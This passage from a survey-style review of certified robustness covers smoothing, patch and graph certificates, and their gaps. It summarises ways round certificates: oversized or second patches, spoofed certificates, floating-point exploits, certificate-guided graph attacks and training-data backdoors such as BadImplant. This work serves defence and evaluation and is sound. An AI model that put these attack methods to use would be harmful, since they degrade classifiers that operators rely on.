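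The proof of the graph certificate, which Khilji and colleagues do not examine, has a similar gap. It assumes that the filter keeps the same share of copies whether or not they contain the attacker's edges. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the classifier is confident in only 10% of the clean graph's noisy copies and always answers A in those. The filter discards the rest, so A wins unanimously and the published rule certifies three added edges. The attacker then adds one edge that makes the classifier confidently answer B whenever the edge survives, which happens in 20% of copies. The other 80% look like copies of the clean graph, so the filter keeps a tenth of them, and B wins with votes from 20% of all copies to A's 8%.

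A sound version counts each label's votes as a share of all noisy copies, including the discarded ones, and assumes the attacker can turn discarded copies into votes for a rival label. The published graph results that use the filter need to be recalculated this way. The error may be small for added edges, because the confidence threshold used for them was only 0.2 and probably removed few votes.

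### Graph certificates side by side

The table leaves out the vote filter for this reason. All rows use Cora-ML except the one for Amazon2M. The first six rows come from the same study and use the same kind of graph network.

| Method | Setting | Attack | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion noise | Rate 0.8 | 20 deleted edges | 78.1% | 48.8% |
| Deletion noise, cleaned | Rate 0.8 | 20 deleted edges | 79.3% | 61.4% |
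| Addition and deletion noise | Rates 0.2 and 0.6 | 20 added edges | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Addition and deletion noise, cleaned | Rates 0.2 and 0.6 | 20 added edges | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| GNNCert | 20 subgraphs | 7 changed edges | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| GNNCert, cleaned | 20 subgraphs | 7 changed edges | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Node and edge deletion noise | Best of several | 10 new nodes | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| PGNNCert | 60 parts | 25 changes before training | 67.5% | 58.8% |
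| AGNNCert (Amazon2M) | 100 subgraphs | 30 changed edges | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Network that ignores edges | None | Any number of changed edges | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The methods cannot be ranked from the table because the attacks differ too much. A small gap between clean and certified accuracy is of little use by itself for judging a method, since the gap is zero both for the model that guesses and for the network that ignores edges. Among the certificates against changed edges on Cora-ML, only GNNCert with cleaning matches the network that ignores edges at the listed budget. The difference between 74.2% and 74.0% is not meaningful because the studies used different data splits.

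### What high dimension does to smoothing

Gaussian smoothing has a further limit when an attacker may change every pixel slightly. The certified radius is a Euclidean length. Changing each of $d$ colour values by $\epsilon$ produces a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so a radius $R$ covers only

$$\epsilon=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}$$

per value. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the square root of that is 388. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers less than half a brightness step out of 255. Covering eight steps would take a radius of about 12. Even with 100,000 unanimous samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. In 2020, Blum and colleagues proved that changing the noise distribution does not solve this problem. Any noise that certifies such changes for every base classifier must grow roughly with $\sqrt d$.

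This limit does not apply when the radius counts changed edges. The proof for edge noise depends only on the entries the attacker changes, because the noise at all other entries cancels out. With deletion-only noise, a given vote share certifies the same number of changed edges in a graph of a thousand nodes as in one of a million. Graph size matters indirectly when the noise also adds edges. At an addition rate of 0.2, each node receives about 560 false edges on Cora-ML and about 3,900 on PubMed, which is why PubMed exhausted the memory. Larger graphs would need a lower addition rate to keep the number of false edges per node constant, and that weakens the certificate against added edges.

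The limit does not apply to patch votes either, because they depend on how many columns the patch touches, not on how much each pixel changes. If the resolution doubles and the patch and columns grow in proportion, the patch touches almost the same share of columns. Double masking likewise needs no more masks if the patch covers the same share of the image, so higher resolution mainly adds computation for both methods.

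### Fewer predictions per certificate

Certification by random noise usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 predictions per input. The easiest way to reduce this number is to accept a smaller maximum radius. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and an error probability of 0.001, 100 samples can certify a radius of up to 1.5σ if they all get the same prediction, which is about 40% of the 3.81σ possible with 100,000 samples. Other methods adjust the number of samples to each input or use tighter confidence intervals, without weakening the guarantee.

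*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input with samples from a simple distribution. To fit that distribution, the method approximates the network by a linear function around the input and calculates how the noise would spread the class scores. This reduced the computation per input by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to a factor of 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

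The method also works without training on noisy images, but without a bound on the approximation error, its result is an estimate and not a proof. The confidence bound covers random error in sampling from the fitted distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. The linear step assumes small noise, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97 on an ImageNet image.

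LipNeXt makes one prediction per image, without sampling, and keeps a full guarantee for every input. In experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was 41.2%, compared with 56.1% for randomised smoothing with 2,000 predictions. The largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters, so each of its predictions takes more computation than one from a small network.

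### Proxy certificates and an average guarantee

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a different compromise, which keeps randomised smoothing but weakens what the certificate promises. A cheap test, the proxy, decides whether to approve each prediction. It might, for example, approve an image if the classifier's highest score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The method sets the threshold on a calibration set of clean, unlabelled images so that

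$$\Pr\big(\text{the proxy approves } \tilde x\ \text{ and }\ f(\tilde x)\ne f(x)\big)\le\alpha$$

where $x$ is a future clean image, $\tilde x$ is its attacked version, and $f$ is the classifier that chooses the label. The calibration images are clean, so the method uses the smoothing bound to allow for the attack. With Gaussian noise, the error rate on noisy copies of the clean images must stay below

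$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, $r=0.14$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this is about 2.7%. At a radius of 1 it would be about 0.013%. In the version that uses only one noisy copy of each calibration image, verifying such a low rate would take at least 7,400 images even if the proxy made no errors on them. This helps explain why the method works best at small radii.

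The next table gives the ImageNet results at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Images approved | Predictions for certification | Predictions including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

Certification takes one prediction instead of 1,950, but choosing the label still takes a vote of 50 predictions, so the whole process is about 39 times as fast. The combined method certifies slightly more images than smoothing alone because either test can certify an image, but its guarantee also holds only on average.

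With $\alpha=0.05$, the proxy may wrongly approve up to 5% of all attacked images. If it approves 56% of them, as many as one approval in eleven could be wrong. The bound is an average over both images and calibration sets, so errors may cluster in one class, and the rate for a particular calibration set can exceed 5%. Smoothing's error probability, by contrast, applies to each image separately. The proxy's guarantee also assumes that the clean images behind future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could pick those on which the proxy fails, and the 5% limit would no longer apply.

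## Attacks and conditions that a certificate does not cover

A sound certificate rules out every attack in its threat model, but a real attacker can use attacks outside it. The proof also depends on the defender's setup, such as which model is running and how the computer rounds numbers. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) concludes from gaps like these that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

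### The argument that certified does not mean secure

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. Papers usually describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree only if the input is clean and the model has classified it correctly, which the operator of a deployed system cannot check.

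An input can receive a certificate even if its label is wrong or an attacker has already altered it. In an extreme example, a useless smoothed classifier gives the same class 75% of the vote on every possible image. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, every image still gets a certified radius of at least 0.34.

The size of the attack also matters. If a clean image and its altered version get different labels, a valid certificate for the altered version cannot extend as far as the clean image, so the attacker's change must be larger than the certified radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) used such large changes to produce adversarial images with "spoofed" certificates. If the attacker is limited to the certified budget, a certificate for the received input shows that the attack has not changed the label, which is the principle behind *MRCert*. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point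 out that real attackers do not necessarily stay within the budget.

They also argue that only the absence of a certificate is currently informative in a reliable way. That is hard to accept for incomplete certificates, because a missing certificate may only mean that the proof was too loose.

A certificate also assumes a particular kind of change. Many image certificates cover only perturbations up to a certain length, but a slight rotation alters pixels all over the image, so it can far exceed the certified radius while the picture looks almost the same. Limits on patch size or the number of changed edges describe an attacker's abilities more directly, but they still leave out other changes, such as different lighting on a road sign.

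The argument also assumes that operators who take "certified" to mean "safe" may drop other safeguards, in which case the certificate provides "security theater". Cullen and colleagues support this mainly by comparison with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that organisations can use as advertising. They present no observations of operators who use robustness certificates.

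The main reply is that defences without proofs offer less. Xiang and colleagues recall that many such defences were later broken by attacks designed around them. No patch within the size limit can lower double masking's certified accuracy of 62.1%. Cullen and colleagues grant that a partial improvement is still an improvement and object mainly to presenting it as a general guarantee, so the two positions can be compatible.

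### A slightly larger patch, or a second one

Double masking's guarantee no longer holds if the patch is even one pixel larger in each dimension than the defence assumes. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, the defence uses masks of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of 33 pixels. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels that starts at pixel 32, counting from zero, ends at pixel 64. One mask ends at pixel 63 and the next begins at pixel 33, so neither covers the whole patch.

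Of the 36,864 possible positions for the larger patch, there are 1,520 where no mask fully covers it. That is only 4%, but the attacker can choose one of them. In most of these positions, the best mask leaves only a one-pixel-wide strip of the patch visible. That may be too little to fool the classifier, but the proof no longer rules it out.

A second patch causes a bigger problem, even if the attacker alters fewer pixels in total. Two patches of 16 by 16 pixels cover half the area of one 32 by 32 patch, but if they are in opposite corners, no single mask hides both. The attacker can then influence all 36 predictions in the first round. If those predictions are all the same wrong label, the defence returns it without a second round.

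Column voting loses its guarantee more gradually. With columns 19 pixels wide, the usual certificate for one 32-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 100 of the 224 votes. Each of the small patches touches at most 34 columns, so a lead of more than 136 votes is still safe. Only images with a lead of 101 to 136 votes lose their guarantee.

### When the right answer changes

Certification rests on the assumption that no allowed change alters the correct label. This is hard to check for graphs, because people can't tell by looking at a large altered graph whether a node still belongs to the same class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) therefore generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, so they could compute a node's most likely class before and after each change.

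The graphs have 1,000 nodes in two classes. Nodes have about four edges on average, roughly as in the citation network Cora, and most edges connect nodes of the same class. The table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changes when an attacker links them to nodes of the other class. The column headings give the best accuracy possible from node features alone.

| Edges added | Features 59% accurate | Features 68% accurate | Features 93% accurate | Features 99% accurate |
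|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |

Suppose node features alone give 68% accuracy and a model has a valid certificate against three added edges for every node. For almost half the nodes, the certificate covers a graph in which the other class has become more likely, but the model's prediction stays the same. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. Certified accuracy counts it as a success because it compares each prediction with the original label.

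They also measured how much of the robustness seen in ordinary tests lay beyond the point where a node's most likely class had changed. The attacker could change as many edges as the node had, and the test used a deliberately weak attack that links a node to the most similar nodes of the other class. When features alone gave 59% accuracy, this share was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network. Under a stronger attack, it was 11.4%. Combining the network's predictions with known labels from the surrounding graph reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

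Whether over-robustness is harmful depends on what the new edges mean. If someone adds false citations to a biology paper, it is still a biology paper, so its label should stay the same. If someone takes over a social-media account and starts contacting other fraudulent accounts, the new edges are real evidence, and a model that still classifies the account as honest is wrong. An edge budget does not distinguish these cases. The network that ignores edges, used as a baseline for edge certificates, can never respond to such evidence.

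The evidence from real graphs is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true probabilities that generated them. On Cora-ML, the median prediction for a node with one edge withstood more than ten changes under a similar weak attack. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust. They also prove that, for a newly added node, a classifier that always picks the most likely class is both as accurate and as robust as possible by their definition, so protection does not require over-robustness.

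### A proof about a different model

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input. An operator who certifies the vote but then runs the base classifier once per input, perhaps to avoid making 10,000 predictions, has no guarantee.

The base classifier could mislabel every image within the certified radius, including the clean one, without noticeably affecting the smoothed classifier's vote. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of about 194 from the original image, while the certified radius might be 0.64, so noisy copies almost never fall inside it. Trained networks are unlikely to behave this badly, but the certificate does not exclude it.

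A double-masking certificate covers the complete procedure, not the network on its own. Certificates computed from a network's weights apply only to those exact weights. Operators often round weights to fewer digits to make a network faster, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) cites earlier findings that verifiers designed for ordinary computer arithmetic do not necessarily work for such networks.

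### Rounding errors inside the proof

Most proofs assume real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Errors like this can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, and an attacker can look for a harmful input between the two radii.

Jin and colleagues did this first for linear classifiers, whose exact radius is

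$$R=\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights. Their attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tries many nearby values that the computer can represent. In theory, it should never succeed. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, its success rate levelled off at around 50% when ordinary software measured the length of the perturbation. That measurement can itself be rounded down. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the rate was about 5%.

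An attack on neural network verifiers, tested on handwritten digits, searched for a perturbation just large enough to change the prediction, then checked whether the verifier certified a perturbation of that exact length as safe. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 such cases (15.8%) for a normally trained network. Another, based on propagating bounds, wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 for a very small network. For randomised smoothing, the attack's success rate reached 21.1%, although the stated error probability was 0.1%.

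These figures overstate the everyday risk because the tests used radii right at the boundary. The error was sometimes only in the 13th decimal place. But subtracting a small safety margin would not always fix the problem. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with very large inputs and very small weights for which the error reached about 1,000.

A better solution is to store each intermediate result as an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, and to report the lower end of the final interval as the radius. For the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports a similar problem for smoothing. It shows how to construct models that the standard procedure certifies at chosen points despite nearby adversarial examples, and gives a sound procedure that requires negligible extra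 computation for image classification.

Certificates that count votes should be less exposed to rounding errors because they compare whole numbers. They still depend on the classifier giving the same answer whenever it receives the same column, masked image or subgraph. On some hardware, the order of additions can vary between runs, which could change a vote when two classes have almost equal scores.

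### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, since they show where adversarial examples cannot be. The paper recommends limiting access to certificates to people trusted with the model. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) tested a version of this attack on graphs. They computed how many edge changes each node's prediction was certified to withstand, then directed existing attacks towards nodes with low numbers, so that less of the attack budget went to nodes that were hard to change.

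The table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Cora when the attacker can change a number of edges equal to at most 20% of the graph's total. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The middle column shows accuracy when the same attacks are directed towards nodes with few edges, which the attacker can do without a certificate.

| Base attack | Unguided | Guided by number of edges | Guided by certificates |
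|---|---|---|---|
| CW-PGD (after training) | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| CE-PGD (after training) | 71% | 70% | 66% |
| Minmax (before training) | 62% | 61% | 55% |
| MetaTrain (before training) | 68% | 66% | 62% |

Using certificates as a guide improved every attack by four to seven percentage points, more than the simpler guide did. However, no certificate failed in these tests. The certified numbers apply to a smoothed model, while the attacks targeted the plain network, so the numbers served only as a rough ranking of which nodes were easiest to change.

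The attacker in this experiment also computed the certificates, using 200 noisy graphs for attacks after training and 20 for attacks before it. Anyone who can run the model or train a similar one could do the same, so keeping the defender's certificates secret helps mainly against attackers without such access.

### The gap between proofs and attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy that remains under the worst allowed attack, and accuracy under a known attack is an upper bound. The two bounds are comparable only if they come from the same model, test inputs and threat model. The gap between them narrows when a better proof raises the lower bound or a better attack reduces the upper one.

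The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was about four percentage points for the small CIFAR-10 networks that Chiang and colleagues trained, but 74 points for a smoothed model on Cora-ML when an attacker added 50 nodes. Weak attacks may explain part of a gap that wide.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) show in *EvA* that published attacks on graphs had been too weak. The strongest earlier methods follow gradients, which estimate the effect of changing one edge at a time and can be misleading when several edges change together. EvA instead uses evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of possible sets of edge changes and repeatedly combines and randomly modifies the most harmful ones. On average, it reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack did.

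In attacks on single nodes in Cora-ML with up to ten edge changes, the earlier attack failed on 16 nodes and EvA failed on two. At least 14 nodes that had seemed to withstand ten changes were therefore vulnerable. The earlier attack did better when only one change was allowed, so neither attack gives the true limit at every budget.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used the search to remove certificates. The attacker changed edges so that fewer nodes qualified for a smoothing certificate against three deletions, while the smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same. Changing at most 5% of the edges lowered certified accuracy below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Checking predictions on labelled nodes would not reveal this attack, because they remain just as accurate.

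This does not contradict the certificates either, since the attacker can change many more than three edges. It would matter in a system that sends every uncertified prediction to a person for review, because the attacker could create extra work without causing any wrong answers, as with forced alarms in patch detection.

### Tampering before the model is trained

An evasion certificate covers only the trained model it is computed for. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the certificate can still be valid, but it proves that the poisoned model is stable, including any behaviour the attacker has trained into it. It does not show that this model agrees with one trained on clean data.

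A backdoor is the clearest case. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) attaches small trigger graphs to some of the training graphs and gives those training graphs a label the attacker chooses. The trained model behaves almost normally on clean graphs but returns the attacker's label when someone attaches a trigger to a new graph. With three triggers, each leading to a different label, the attack succeeded on at least 89% of test graphs in all five datasets and on more than 96% in four of them. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

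Khan and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the node features at test time and took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies. On graphs made from MNIST digits, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the noise had reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. On graphs made from CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded about 80% of the time even after clean accuracy had halved. On two sets of Reddit discussion graphs, the success rate stayed around 99% at every noise level.

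These results do not refute a certificate, because the study reports no certified radii and the proof does not cover the attack. The attack changes the training data and adds nodes and edges at test time, while the noise affects only features. On the CIFAR-10 graphs, a trigger has about 24 nodes and more than 200 edges. Every noisy copy keeps that structure, which probably explains much of the attack's success. Noise that deletes nodes or edges would be a more relevant test.

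Ordinary poisoning also remains effective. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, trained graph networks on graphs whose edges an attacker had changed. On PubMed, the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network fell from 86.2% to 74.1%. When a fine-tuned language model supplied the node features, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 84.9%. The better features left the model almost as accurate after the attack as the standard network was before it, but they don't guarantee robustness to a stronger attack. Such a guarantee requires a poisoning certificate, such as one based on a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

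### Evidence of use outside research

There is little public evidence that anyone relies on these certificates in practice. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification "have remained at low levels of technology readiness". That judgement is about research, not products, so it does not rule out private use. The experiments on patches and graphs mostly used public benchmarks, which do not show how often real attackers would stay within the stated limits.

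Cullen and colleagues describe two practical obstacles. The first is that prospective users cannot easily compare how much computation different methods need, because papers report it in different ways. The VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on common hardware, but it covers methods that propagate bounds and not randomised smoothing. The second obstacle is the lack of secure, production-ready code. They suggest following OpenDP, an open software project for differential privacy whose development includes rigorous checks of both code and proofs.
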